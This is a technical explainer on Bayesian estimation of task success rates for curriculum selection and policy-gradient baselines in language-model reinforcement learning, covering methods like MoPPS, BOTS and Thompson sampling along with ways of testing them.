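Because the draw is random, unfamiliar tasks have a chance of being chosen. A draw from Beta(10, 10) falls within 0.1 of one half 63% of the time, and a draw from Beta(1, 1) does so 20% of the time. After eight failures, that 20% drops to 1%, so a task that was just unlucky may wait a long time for another try. Its counts don't decay while it waits, because the update covers only the tasks in the batch.

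The main attraction of MoPPS is that its predictions take almost no computation. Qu and colleagues compared it with uniform sampling and with DAPO's refilling. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 48.6% with uniform sampling, 52.0% with refilling and 51.8% with MoPPS. Refilling used 2.9 million attempts, and the other two used 737,000 each. The pattern was the same on a seven-billion-parameter model. MoPPS gained over uniform sampling partly because the uniform run's performance collapsed during training and MoPPS's did not.

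The paper also gives a bound on the estimate's error, but it is too weak to help. At each step, the bound is λ times the previous error plus drift, plus (1 − λ)/2, plus an allowance for sampling noise. Applied repeatedly, the bound approaches a limit that is always above 0.5, but estimating 0.5 for every task, with no data, is never off by more than 0.5.

MoPPS estimates a task's success rate only from past attempts at that task, so it has no data at the start. When Sha and colleagues ran it in their own trainer on a pool of 250 problems, 42.5% of its groups in the first ten steps were uniform, compared with 37.9% for random selection. The difference is well within the variation expected from three runs, but there was clearly no early benefit. At eight problems per step, MoPPS could try at most 80 of the 250 problems in those ten steps, so it was mostly choosing among problems it had never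 seen. Qu and colleagues tried starting from the base model's results on every task, which took about 60,000 extra attempts. This sped up training, but final accuracy was no higher. When they selected tasks using those initial results without updating them, accuracy fell later in training as the results went out of date.

### ThinkPrior: start from another model's results

A different model's results can fill the gap at the start. ThinkPrior has a three-billion-parameter model answer every problem 16 times before a seven-billion-parameter learner begins training. If the smaller model's raw rate on a problem is f, the learner's counts start at

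α = 4f + 0.001 and β = 4(1 − f) + 0.001

The 16 attempts count as about four because they come from a different model. At each step the system computes the expected chance of mixed results for every problem, trains on the eight problems with the highest chance and adds the new results to their counts.

Over 16 runs per method, this produced 55% fewer uniform groups in the first ten steps than the same system starting from (1, 1). Mean accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 0.7 points higher, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5, so there is no sign of a better final model. Combined with DAPO's refilling, ThinkPrior cut the learner's attempts from 8,256 to 7,381 per run with the same accuracy. At a saving of 875 attempts per run, it would take five runs to recover the 4,000 preliminary attempts if every attempt used the same compute, though a smaller model's attempts use less.

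The smaller model can rank the whole pool imperfectly as long as it finds the problems that are of middling difficulty *for the learner*. Sha and colleagues also built a prior from a matrix of many models' results on the problems. This prior ranked difficulty across the pool better than the small model did (a correlation of 0.76 against 0.62), but its lead was smaller among the 76 problems where mixed results were most likely (0.45 against 0.38). Both priors led to similar shares of uniform groups early on.

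ThinkPrior is weakest when the small model fails or succeeds on every attempt at a problem. Of those 76 useful problems, 21 had a raw rate of exactly 0 or 1. By the formula above, a problem with no success in 16 attempts starts with a score of about 0.001, and one with a single success starts at 0.26. Sixteen failures are not nearly enough evidence for such a gap. Shrinking the small model's rate first would help. Replacing 0 with the Jeffreys estimate of 0.5/17 raises the starting score to 0.13. The harm in this experiment was limited, since 69 of the 76 problems had entered training by step 30. But the pool was small, and a task with a score near zero waits much longer in a pool of thousands. ThinkPrior also never discounts old results. On the small pool, it wasted slightly more attempts over the whole run than the version starting from (1, 1).

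### BOTS: place the learner between two reference models

*BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the learner's success rates throughout training from those of a weak and a strong reference model, which it needs for every task. At each step it compares the learner's average on the current batch with the two models' averages on the same batch. If the weak model solves 30%, the strong one 60% and the learner 45%, the learner is halfway between them. It then estimates a halfway rate for every task outside the batch, so a task that the weak model solves 20% of the time and the strong one 80% gets 50%. It smooths the learner's position over several steps to reduce noise.

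Each task's counts combine this borrowed evidence with the task's own results. At every step the system multiplies all counts by 0.9 and adds back a tenth of the starting prior. (Shen and colleagues use λ for the share of the counts removed at each step, so their 0.1 corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9 here.) A task in the batch then gains its 16 real results, while any other task gains 1.6 pseudo-attempts at the interpolated rate, a tenth as many. The system then selects tasks as MoPPS does, with random draws and a target of 0.5.

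A task that never enters a batch settles at 16 borrowed pseudo-attempts plus the prior, which gives the system a moderately firm estimate of its success rate. Real attempts are discounted quickly. Ten steps after a group of 16, they count as fewer than six, against about 15 borrowed ones. In a large pool where a task returns after a hundred steps or more, its own earlier results count for almost nothing. Direct evidence therefore mainly affects tasks that the system selects often.

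Experiments by Shen and colleagues support a small amount of borrowing. They varied the weight on borrowed evidence while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with three runs per setting. With no borrowed evidence, task selection was almost random early in training. With full weight, it drifted towards tasks the learner had already mastered. With weights of 0.05 to 0.2, training matched the best accuracy of random selection with 64% to 72% as many steps. Both extremes of the discount also caused problems. The estimates lagged behind the learner with no forgetting, and the choices became nearly random with complete forgetting.

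Other settings gave less consistent results. A seven-billion-parameter model needed half as many steps as it did with random selection on logic puzzles, but 6% more on programming. Its best accuracy in the full run was 0% to 5% higher, in relative terms, than with random selection. The comparison with MoPPS is also not quite fair, because Shen and colleagues represented it by their own system without borrowing or forgetting, while MoPPS itself allows forgetting through a discount.

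The method adds less than 0.2% to the computation used in training. Some public datasets include reference results. For other datasets, a developer must run two reference models on the whole pool of tasks. The interpolation also assumes that the learner improves along the line from the weak model to the strong one. If neither reference model solves a task, its estimated success rate is 0 however capable the learner becomes. If the learner is better than both, the system has to extrapolate, which Shen and colleagues found less accurate.

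### Share results between similar tasks

Liu and colleagues estimate a problem's success rate using results from other problems instead of other models. Their system converts each problem's text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and apparent difficulty, links each problem to its nearest neighbours and sorts the pool into 320 groups. Each group has a shared success rate with its own Beta counts. Problems are assigned to groups probabilistically, and new results change the assignments. If the model fails a problem more often than the group's rate implies, the system moves that problem, and to a lesser degree its neighbours, towards a group with a lower rate. For a problem with past results, the estimate is the average of its group's rate and its own historical rate.

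They compared several estimators along the same training run, using eight fresh attempts per problem as the reference. The table gives mean absolute errors for a 1.5-billion-parameter and a one-billion-parameter model, together with the extra computation for the larger one:

| Estimator | 1.5B, early | 1.5B, late | 1B, early | 1B, late | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared groups | 0.290 | 0.123 | 0.197 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
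| MoPPS | 0.373 | 0.118 | 0.413 | 0.109 | – |
| One test of every problem before training | 0.116 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.154 | 30 |
| A fresh test before each step | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 45 |

Sharing adds almost no overhead and helps early, but by the end it has no advantage on the larger model. Even the early advantage may have little to do with the groups. Early on, MoPPS and another method based on past results had identical errors, and their estimates had no measurable correlation with the true success rates. This suggests that both were giving every problem the same estimate, probably 0.5. Much of the improvement might come from replacing 0.5 with the average success rate of recent batches, a version of the empirical Bayes target described earlier, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

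The fixed half-and-half average is a weakness because shrinkage towards a group should fade as a task's own results accumulate, and here it never does. Suppose a group's success rate is 0.6 and one problem in it has a steady success rate of 0.1. Its estimate stays near 0.35, so a system that favours tasks of middling difficulty will keep choosing it, unless the results eventually move it to another group. Liu and colleagues also use the full history without discounting older results, and argue that the resulting lag affects related problems alike and leaves their ranking intact. But choosing tasks near a target success rate requires accurate estimates as well as a correct ranking. If every estimate is 0.2 too low, the tasks that appear to be at 0.5 are really at 0.7.

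### Spread the attempts unevenly

CurES picks tasks at random, with a probability that rises with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's success rate, and then divides the attempts among them to minimise noise in the batch's update. If task i gets nᵢ attempts and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the gradient from one attempt, that noise is proportional to the sum of σᵢ²/nᵢ. For a fixed total number of attempts, this sum is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to σᵢ. If right and wrong answers have gradients of similar length, σᵢ is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the same quantity used to choose tasks. If two tasks with p = 0.5 and p = 0.05 share 16 attempts, they should then get 11 and 5, which lowers the noise by 13% compared with eight each.

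To estimate p, the system splits its training problems into 15 subsets. It makes four preliminary attempts at each problem in a subset, adds new results for ten steps, then moves to the next subset and makes fresh estimates. This limits the lag but requires repeated testing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.9% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 41.6% with GRPO and 42.8% with the best earlier method in the comparison. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but GRPO used less computation because it made no preliminary attempts.

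Zhou and colleagues also pick tasks at random, favouring those of middling difficulty, so that the learner keeps seeing some easy and hard ones. Their published setting mostly defeats this aim, because a task's chance of selection is proportional to (p(1 − p))⁵⁰. A task with p = 0.3 is therefore about 6,000 times less likely to be picked than one with p = 0.5.

In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) allocate attempts in the opposite way from CurES. They argue that a middling task usually gives mixed results after a few attempts, so the remaining attempts should go to tasks that have had only failures or only successes. Their system, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts with a Beta(1, 1) belief about each task's success rate and assigns attempts one at a time. It aims to maximise the smallest reward variance in the batch by the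 time the budget is used up.

Suppose a batch has two tasks and one attempt left. Task A has one success and one failure, and task B has two failures. B's variance is 0, so the smallest variance in the batch stays at 0 if A gets the attempt. The belief about B is Beta(1, 3), so the next attempt at B succeeds with probability ¼. Success would give B one pass in three, with a variance of 2/9. The expected smallest variance is then ¼ · 2/9 = 0.056, compared with 0 for another attempt at A, so B gets the attempt. Repeating this comparison backwards from the last attempt to the first gives the best choice for every possible set of counts. The system stores these choices in a table before training and looks them up afterwards.

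The gain comes from taking attempts away from a task only after it has already given mixed results. If a task at p = 0.5 and one at p = 0.05 are assigned 4 and 12 attempts in advance, instead of 8 each, the first task's chance of mixed results falls from 0.99 to 0.88 and the second's rises from 0.34 to 0.46, so the two changes almost cancel.

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tested adaptive allocation on 14 combinations of model and dataset with three variants of GRPO, and it gave higher accuracy in all 42 comparisons, by 0.15 to 11 points. The gains were larger on datasets with a wider spread of difficulty. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose among six objectives by comparing accuracy on the same test sets that they used for the final results.

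The table limits the method to tiny batches. With eight attempts per task, a batch of four tasks has about 77 million possible sets of counts, and a batch of eight has about 27 quadrillion. A large batch would have to be split into small groups, with no way to move attempts between them. Each attempt must also finish before the system can assign the next, which is slow for long answers. Finally, every task starts from (1, 1) at every step, so the system has to relearn each time that a hopeless task is hopeless, and may use much of the budget doing so. Discounted counts from earlier visits would be a better starting point, but they are rarely whole numbers, so they do not fit the table.

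### V0.5: stop when the evidence agrees with the prediction

Zhang and colleagues add attempts for a different purpose, which is to check the frozen value model's prediction in their fused baseline. Their rule weighs the expected gain in accuracy from one more attempt against a fixed cost, c. As before, d is the gap between the prediction and the raw rate on a 0-to-1 scale. After k attempts, let

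D = 4d² − 1/k, or 0 if this is negative

be the part of the gap that chance cannot explain. (The 4 comes from their −1 and +1 scoring.) The estimated squared error of the baseline is D/(kD + 1), and one more attempt reduces it by about the square of that amount. Sampling stops once the reduction is no larger than c, which is the same as

k ≥ 1/√c − 1/D

They set c = 0.0039, so 1/√c is 16. If D is 0, sampling stops at once.

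Each task gets four attempts, then two more at a time for as long as the rule requires. Suppose the prediction is 0.5. If the first four attempts include both successes and failures, they agree with the prediction, as in the earlier example, and sampling stops. If all four fail, D is 0.75 and the rule requires at least 14.7 attempts. If the next two both succeed, the raw rate rises to 0.33, the gap is small enough and sampling stops at six. If every further attempt fails, sampling continues to 16. After four attempts, the rule almost always either stops sampling or requires at least 10 attempts.

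The rule can stop too early or continue too long. It uses the same loose test as the fused baseline, so with a prediction of 0.5 and a true rate of 0.25, it stops after four attempts 68% of the time. If the prediction is far too high for a task that the learner can't solve, the system makes up to 16 attempts for a group that is likely to be uniform. The extra attempts go to tasks where the value model was wrong, which are not necessarily those where the learner has most to gain. To keep the hardware busy, Zhang and colleagues also halt generation for the whole batch once fewer than a quarter of its tasks still need attempts, so some conflicts stay unresolved.

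## Guard against estimates that shape their own future data

When a system picks tasks by their estimated success rates, those estimates determine which tasks get new attempts, and only new attempts can correct the estimates. If the system prefers high estimates, a task whose estimate is too high gets more attempts, which soon bring the estimate down, but a task whose estimate is too low gets none, so the error stays.

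The bandit problem is the simplest case of this loop, because the learner gets a result only for the option it chose. Researchers judge the learner by its *regret*, the expected number of successes it loses by not always choosing the best option.

### The best-looking of 100 equal tasks

Suppose 100 tasks all have p = 0.5, and each is attempted eight times. The highest raw rate averages 0.91, because 97% of the time at least one task has seven or more successes. A developer who picks that task and expects nine successes in the next ten attempts will get five on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. With sixteen attempts per task, the highest raw rate still averages 0.80.

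Shrinkage removes this error only if the prior is right. The winner's estimate still averages 0.83 with the prior (1, 1). A prior fitted to the batch does much better, because these raw rates differ only by noise. In about half of such batches, the estimated spread of the true rates is zero or below, so every task's estimate is the batch mean, close to 0.5. If the estimated spread is one standard deviation too high, the winner's estimate is about 0.56.

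### An option abandoned too early

A *greedy* learner always chooses the option with the highest estimate. Suppose it has a familiar option with a well-established success rate of 30%, and a new one that succeeds 70% of the time. With the prior (1, 1), the new option's estimate starts at 0.5, so the learner tries it. If the first two attempts fail, the estimate drops to 0.25 and the learner returns to the familiar option. That option's estimate stays at 0.3, so the learner never tries the new one again.

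| Estimate for the new option | Chance of abandoning it for good |
|---|---|
| Raw rate, after one compulsory attempt | 32% |
| Posterior mean, prior (1, 1) | 10% |
| Posterior mean, prior (4, 1) | under 0.01% |
| Posterior mean, prior (1, 4) | 100% (never tried) |

The optimistic prior (4, 1) protects the new option because its estimate falls below 0.3 only after nine straight failures. But an option that never works also gets nine attempts, instead of two with the prior (1, 1).

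More attempts at the start don't solve the problem. However long the initial trial is, a greedy learner can abandon the better of two options, with a probability at least proportional to the gap between their success rates. The proof is an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that learners using Bayesian estimates can fail in similar ways.

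Greedy selection can still work well when there are many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) shows that, under conditions on how success rates are distributed, a greedy learner's regret over T choices grows about as fast as √T once there are more than √T options. Losing one good option matters little if others are nearly as good. This is less reassuring for training, where the learner should improve on many tasks and every abandoned one is a loss.

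### A task dropped as solved

Some systems remove a task once the learner seems to have mastered it. If the rule is eight successes in eight attempts, a task with p = 0.7 has a 0.7⁸, or about 6%, chance of being removed. Over four sets of eight attempts, the chance rises to 21%, even if the learner does not improve. A removed task produces no new results, so the system can't reverse a mistaken removal or detect that the learner has got worse at the task.

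Smoothing with the prior (1, 1) doesn't help, because it gives 0.9 to every task with eight successes in eight attempts, and a cut-off at 0.9 then removes the same tasks. Shrinking toward a target that differs between tasks can help. For a task from a source with an average of 0.4, a prior of strength 8 turns eight successes into an estimate of 0.70, and the task stays. Requiring a second perfect group before removing a task also works, since a task with p = 0.7 succeeds on all 16 attempts only 0.3% of the time.

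### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for clinical trials, where doctors want to find the best treatment without giving too many patients a worse one. It chooses the option with the highest random draw from its posterior, so each option's chance of selection equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best. In the example above, the new option has a Beta(1, 3) posterior after two failures. A draw from it exceeds 0.3 with probability 0.7³, so the option still has a 34% chance of being chosen next. After ten failures the chance is 2%. It never reaches zero, so an option that has a run of bad luck can still be tried again.

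Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that if the true success rates come from the prior Thompson sampling uses, its average regret over n choices among K options is at most 14√(nK). For some priors, no method can have a regret below √(nK)/20. For ten options and a million choices, the upper bound is about 44,000 lost successes, or 4.4% of the choices. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) shows that, on average, Thompson sampling picks an option other than the best at most twice as often as any other method does, and that no smaller factor than two holds in general.

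These theorems do not cover the task-selection systems described earlier. Qu et al. and Shen et al. sample from the same kind of posterior, but they look for tasks with success rates near 0.5, and their learner changes as it trains.

### What a wrong prior costs

Thompson sampling recovers from a wrong prior, but the time it needs rises steeply with the prior's strength. In the example, suppose the prior for the new option has a mean of 0.1, when the true rate is 0.7:

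| Prior for the new option | Strength | Chance of choosing it | Average wait for the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 10 | 4.0% | 25 choices |
| (2, 18) | 20 | 1.0% | 96 choices |
| (4, 36) | 40 | 0.08% | about 1,260 choices |

Each choice spent waiting loses 0.4 successes on average. A greedy learner with any of these priors would wait forever.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out the worst-case regret in a simplified problem where the true model is one of the candidates the learner considers. If the prior gives the true model probability q, regret over T choices is at most of order √(T/q) when q is small, and √((1 − q)T) when q is close to 1. Both rates are the best possible, so cutting q from 4% to 1% doubles the worst-case regret.

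Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any prior. They measure the error by the total-variation distance ε, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. Over H choices with success rates between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior costs at most

2H² · ε

successes on average. One factor of H arises because the two versions of the learner can diverge at any of the H choices, and the other because a divergence can affect all the choices. The authors prove that some priors do cause losses of this order.

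This guarantee is strong when the prior is nearly correct but uninformative otherwise, because once H exceeds 1/(2ε), the bound is larger than the total number of successes available. For example, the priors (1, 1) and (2, 2) look alike but are 0.19 apart, so the bound is useless from the third choice on.

Other results suggest that a prior that is too wide does much less harm than one that is too narrow and wrong. In a related problem with normally distributed rewards, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) shows that a wide prior adds a one-off amount of regret from exploration, which does not grow with the number of choices. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) varied the prior's mean and width in simulations and found almost no effect on how fast regret grew. But *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes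 that the standard guarantees assume wide priors, and that Thompson sampling can do badly when the prior gives the best option too little chance of being best.

In the long run, data outweigh any fixed prior that gives every success rate some probability. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) warns that the worst-case loss from a wrong prior can initially grow with the square of the number of choices. A training run that visits each task only four times is far too short to rely on the long-run result.

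### Averages that come out too low

Adaptive choice also biases the raw rates. In an example from *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), a learner tries two options once each, then gives a third attempt to the one with the higher raw rate, or to the first option if they tie. If both options have a true success rate of 0.5, each one's final raw rate averages 0.44.

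An option that starts with a success usually gets another attempt, which pulls its average back towards 0.5. An option that starts with a failure often gets no further attempt and keeps its raw rate of 0. Because high estimates get corrected more often than low ones, the average across options is too low.

Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is never positive under two conditions. First, a better record must never make the learner less likely to choose an option. Second, if the learner doesn't choose an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. The bias is zero only if the number of attempts at an option doesn't depend on its results. Greedy choice and Thompson sampling both meet the conditions. In simulations, the bias for the best option faded under a method that deliberately explores uncertain options, but persisted under greedy choice, which sometimes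 permanently abandons the best option.

This downward bias and the winner's curse occur in the same experiment, though they seem to contradict each other. Each option's final raw rate averages 0.44, which is too low, while the higher of the two rates averages 0.69, which is too high.

The direction of the bias depends on which results end the sampling. Suppose a task gets eight attempts, then eight more unless the first eight make the system drop it. If the system drops tasks with no successes, a task with p = 0.2 has an average raw rate of 0.183. If it drops tasks with eight successes, a task with p = 0.7 averages 0.709. A system that selects tasks of medium difficulty drops both kinds, so it tends to push the recorded rates of hard tasks down and those of easy tasks up. The average error is small because the first eight attempts usually don't trigger the rule, but a task with p = 0.2 that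 is dropped for having no successes has a recorded rate of 0.

### Why the posterior can survive selection

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the whole record, which is the product of the chance of each choice the learner made given the earlier results and the chance of each result given p. The choices depend on p only through results already in the record, so their factors don't contain p and cancel when the posterior is normalized. Three successes in eight attempts therefore give the same posterior whether the developer fixed the number at eight in advance or the learner stopped because of the results. Simchowitz and colleagues use this property in their proof.

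If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prior (1, 1) is correct. A task with eight successes in eight attempts then gets an estimate of 0.9, and such tasks succeed 90% of the time on average, even if the developer picked them as the best of a hundred, so the posterior mean needs no further correction for the winner's curse.

A wrong prior gives only part of this protection. The estimate is a weighted average that gives the raw rate weight 1 − w and the target weight w, so a share 1 − w of the raw rate's selection error remains. In the example of 100 equal tasks, the winner's raw rate is 0.41 too high. The prior (1, 1) gives w = 0.2, which leaves an error of 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33.

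The protection also requires a complete record. Suppose a training system discards uniform groups, as DAPO does, and updates its counts only from the groups it keeps. A task with p = 0.05 and eight attempts per group would have an average raw rate of 0.15, because every recorded group contains at least one success. The system should add the discarded groups to the counts even if it doesn't train on them.

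### Baselines that make the learner commit

Policy gradient training has the same loop, since each update changes which answers the learner gives next. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged, but it changes the individual updates, which determine what the learner samples afterwards.

Suppose a learner has two approaches to a task. Approach A works 60% of the time and approach B 90% of the time, and the learner uses A in 95% of its attempts, so its overall success rate p is about 0.62. With a baseline of 0.62, an attempt using A has an average advantage of −0.02 and one using B has +0.28. With a baseline of 0.3, A gets +0.3 and B gets +0.6, so sampling either approach makes that approach more likely, and the learner mostly samples A. On average, the rare large updates towards B still balance the frequent updates towards A, but a learner that happens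 not to sample B for a while becomes steadily less likely to do so.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this *committal* behaviour. They studied it mainly with the natural policy gradient, a version that makes larger updates for unlikely answers. In a problem with two options that had fixed rewards of 1 and 0, they set the baseline to −1, so even the worse option got a positive advantage. They did 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse option.

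To separate this effect from variance, they took the baseline that minimises variance and moved it up or down by ½, which raises the variance equally. With three options paying 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 option, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best option. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also got stuck. With the average reward, the usual baseline, every run reached the best option, though sometimes slowly.

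Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* why the average reward works as a baseline. Without a baseline, an option's score rises by a similar amount or more each time the learner samples it, and the chance of trying anything else falls exponentially, so the learner may never try another option. An average-reward baseline approaches the option's own reward as the learner comes to favour that option, so the advantage (the reward minus the baseline) shrinks towards zero. The chance of trying something else then falls no faster than 1/t after t steps, which is slow enough that the learner is certain to try every option again.

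With this baseline, the learner eventually reaches the best option with probability 1, although the variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. Convergence can be slow. In a simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, a learner that started with an 88% preference for the second-best option took about eight million steps to leave it.

The proof uses the true average reward and doesn't cover estimates. By the same reasoning, an estimate that stays below p would weaken the protection, and shrinkage can keep it there in two ways. An estimate based on old results lags behind an improving learner, although it catches up when progress slows. A fixed prior is worse on easy tasks, because its bias doesn't go away. With the prior (1, 1), eight attempts and no history, the estimate for a task with p = 0.95 averages 0.86, so the learner's usual approach keeps getting a positive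 push. On hard tasks the same prior makes the baseline too high, which encourages the learner to keep trying other answers.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied a baseline shared between easy and hard environments, which is equivalent to full shrinkage to the batch mean. In one of their examples, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. A learner that picks each action equally often averages 0.8 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, so the shared baseline is 0.5. The worst action in the easy environment then gets a positive advantage, and the best action in the hard one gets a negative advantage. In this example, partial shrinkage avoids the problem if the weight on the shared mean is below 2/3.

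They then gave the critic each environment's number so that it could learn a separate baseline for each. Across 16 video games, average scores on unseen levels rose by 21% or 41%, depending on the design. They also prove that with the ordinary policy gradient, every baseline in their simple model eventually leads to the best action. The harm is therefore slower, less steady learning, which still matters when training is short.

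Language-model training may be less sensitive, since even constant baselines of 0 and 1 made little difference to accuracy in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

### Bayesian-Agent and its control

The loop can also occur outside training. Bayesian-Agent, by Wu and colleagues, keeps posteriors for an agent's written instructions and uses these estimates to edit the instructions. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the edits change how later tasks turn out.

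The system flags a set of instructions for retirement once it has failed at least three times and its estimated success rate, using the prior (1, 1), is below 0.45. Three failures in five uses are enough, so instructions that work 60% of the time have about a 32% chance of being flagged within five uses. In one published example, the flagged instructions already had 56 results and stayed in use during a further repair attempt, so retirement signals a need for redesign and does not stop new results from being collected.

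The earlier comparison with raw success rates looks different next to a run in which the system didn't change the instructions at all. These are the numbers of financial-reasoning tasks solved, out of 40:

| Software and model | No changes | Guided by raw rates | Guided by posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own software, smaller model | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| Own software, larger model | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| Other software, smaller model | 18 | 21 | 21 |
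| Other software, larger model | 24 | 23 | 26 |

On the group's own software, the posterior version beat unchanged instructions by only two or three tasks. Most of its lead over the raw-rate version came from that version doing worse than unchanged instructions. That fits the greedy example, where acting on one or two results did lasting damage, but the posterior version also differed from the control in the other ways described earlier.

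Wu and colleagues also reran the tasks in a different order. The order of a fixed set of results doesn't affect a posterior, but here early results change the instructions, which affect later results. The posterior version solved 27 financial tasks instead of 28, and the raw-rate version solved 15 both times. This is mildly reassuring, though one reordering isn't enough to tell how much the outcome varies.

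### When shrinkage helps a learner that picks its own data

The prior that gives the most accurate estimates can be a bad one for greedy choice. A prior fitted to a pool of options has the pool's average as its mean, and the best option found so far is usually above that average. A greedy learner would then never try anything new. In the example, a pool average of 0.2 keeps the learner with the familiar option at 0.3. To try new options, a greedy learner needs a prior mean above the best known rate, which makes its estimates somewhat less accurate. Thompson sampling can use the fitted prior because its draws reflect the pool's spread as well as its average.

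The same conflict arises when a system looks for tasks with success rates near 0.5. The prior (1, 1) gives every untried task an estimate of exactly 0.5, so a greedy system tries them all before returning to most of the others. A prior fitted at the start of a run with an average success rate of 0.07 puts untried tasks far from 0.5, so a system that chose by posterior mean alone would keep returning to the few tasks with a past success.

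Strong priors need a safeguard in either case. If one choice in 20 goes to an option picked at random, the new option in the example gets its first attempt within about 40 choices instead of 1,260, even with the prior (4, 36). Similarly, Chung and colleagues prove that policy gradients are guaranteed to converge to the best action if every action is sampled with a sufficiently large probability at each step.

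A developer who reports the success rate of selected tasks should measure it on attempts that weren't used to select them, unless there is good evidence for the prior. For baselines, shrinking an easy task's estimate towards the average of a harder batch makes it too low, which is riskier than making it too high. Easy tasks therefore need a lower weight on the batch average or a shrinkage target of their own.

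## Check that shrinkage helps in a given system

Whether shrinkage helps depends on the learner, its tasks and the training setup, so a developer needs to test it in their own system. Three tests are useful. The *rate test* compares estimated success rates with accurate ones, the *gradient test* compares updates at a fixed policy, and the *training test* compares finished models. Each test is closer to the developer's goal than the one before, but an estimator can pass one and fail the next.

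### The rate test

To check whether shrinkage helps, a team can freeze the model, pick a few hundred tasks at random and make 128 extra attempts at each. The share of successes on each task, called the *reference rate*, stands in for the unknown p. The team then makes a separate group of attempts at each task, as many as in training. It computes every candidate estimate from that group and any stored counts, and averages each estimate's squared distances from the reference rates. With 200 tasks, the reference rates take 25,600 attempts, as many as 25 training steps on 128 tasks with eight attempts each. Kim and colleagues made about 885,000 extra attempts in their error study, 1.6 times as many as in the training run itself.

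A reference rate is a raw rate from a large group, so it has a variance of p(1 − p)/128, which is at most 0.002. This adds the same amount to every estimator's measured error:

measured error = MSE + p(1 − p)/128

The ranking of the estimators therefore stays the same on average. For a task with p = 0.5 and eight attempts, the measured error is 0.033 instead of 0.031 for the raw rate and 0.022 instead of 0.020 for the Laplace estimate, so a 36% improvement looks like 34%. Subtracting r(1 − r)/127 from each measured error, where r is the reference rate, removes the excess on average.

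This works only if the small group is separate from the 128 attempts. Otherwise, the raw rate and the reference share some random error, which makes the raw rate look more accurate than it is.

Noise in the references matters more if the developer puts them into the MSE formulas, as Kim and colleagues did. The noise barely changes the raw rate's calculated error, but it exaggerates the changes between visits and so raises the calculated error of estimates that use history. If one earlier visit has weight w, the noise adds w² times the sum of the two reference variances. At w = 0.5 and p = 0.5, this is 0.001 with 128-attempt references. With 16-attempt references it is 0.008, or a quarter of the raw rate's error.

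In Kim and colleagues' study, the distortion at the fourth visit was small, about 0.0002 for λ = 0.4, where the average MSE was 0.0083, and about 0.0005 for λ = 1. Because the distortion grows with λ, noisy references make the best λ look slightly lower than it is. Relying on the formulas also means assuming the code is correct, whereas a direct comparison runs the real code and can expose mistakes such as counts stored under the wrong task.

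The developer should report the errors separately for tasks with p below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.9, and above 0.9. In the earlier mixed batch, shrinkage cut the average error by more than two thirds but made the error on the hard tasks almost seven times as large. It is best to sort the tasks into groups with half of the extra attempts and measure the error with the other half. If the same attempts are used for both, some tasks end up in the hardest group because their reference is too low by chance, which makes high estimates look worse than they are.

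### The gradient test

The gradient test also starts from a frozen policy, which generates many answers to a pool of tasks. The gradient computed from all of these answers is the reference. For each baseline, the test measures the average squared distance between the reference and the gradients computed from many batches of the usual training size. Every baseline should be tested on the same batches, so that only the baseline differs. The gradient comparison by Zeng and colleagues, described earlier, was a test of this kind.

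Squared distance from the reference favours short updates. As shown earlier, the plain group mean gives exactly the leave-one-out update multiplied by (N − 1)/N, so the two updates point in the same direction. When noise dominates the gradient, as it usually does for small batches, this factor alone makes the group mean look up to 23% better with eight attempts per task and up to 75% better with two. Multiplying each method's gradients by a constant, so that their average is as long as the reference, avoids this.

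The pool of tasks also needs to be large. Each of Zeng and colleagues' small batches contained 64 of the 128 questions in the pool. If no question repeats within a batch, a batch that covers half the pool has only about half the usual noise from the choice of questions. Their training batches came from almost 18,000 questions, so this noise is about twice as large there, and a better baseline removes a smaller share of the total noise. The modest reductions they measured are therefore probably still larger than those in real training.

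### The training test

A finished model's score depends on two kinds of random choice. The *evaluation seed* sets the choices the model makes when it answers the test questions. The *training seed* sets those made during training, such as the order of the tasks and the answers the model samples. Repeating the evaluation shows how precise one model's score is. A claim about a method requires several training runs, because each run produces a different model.

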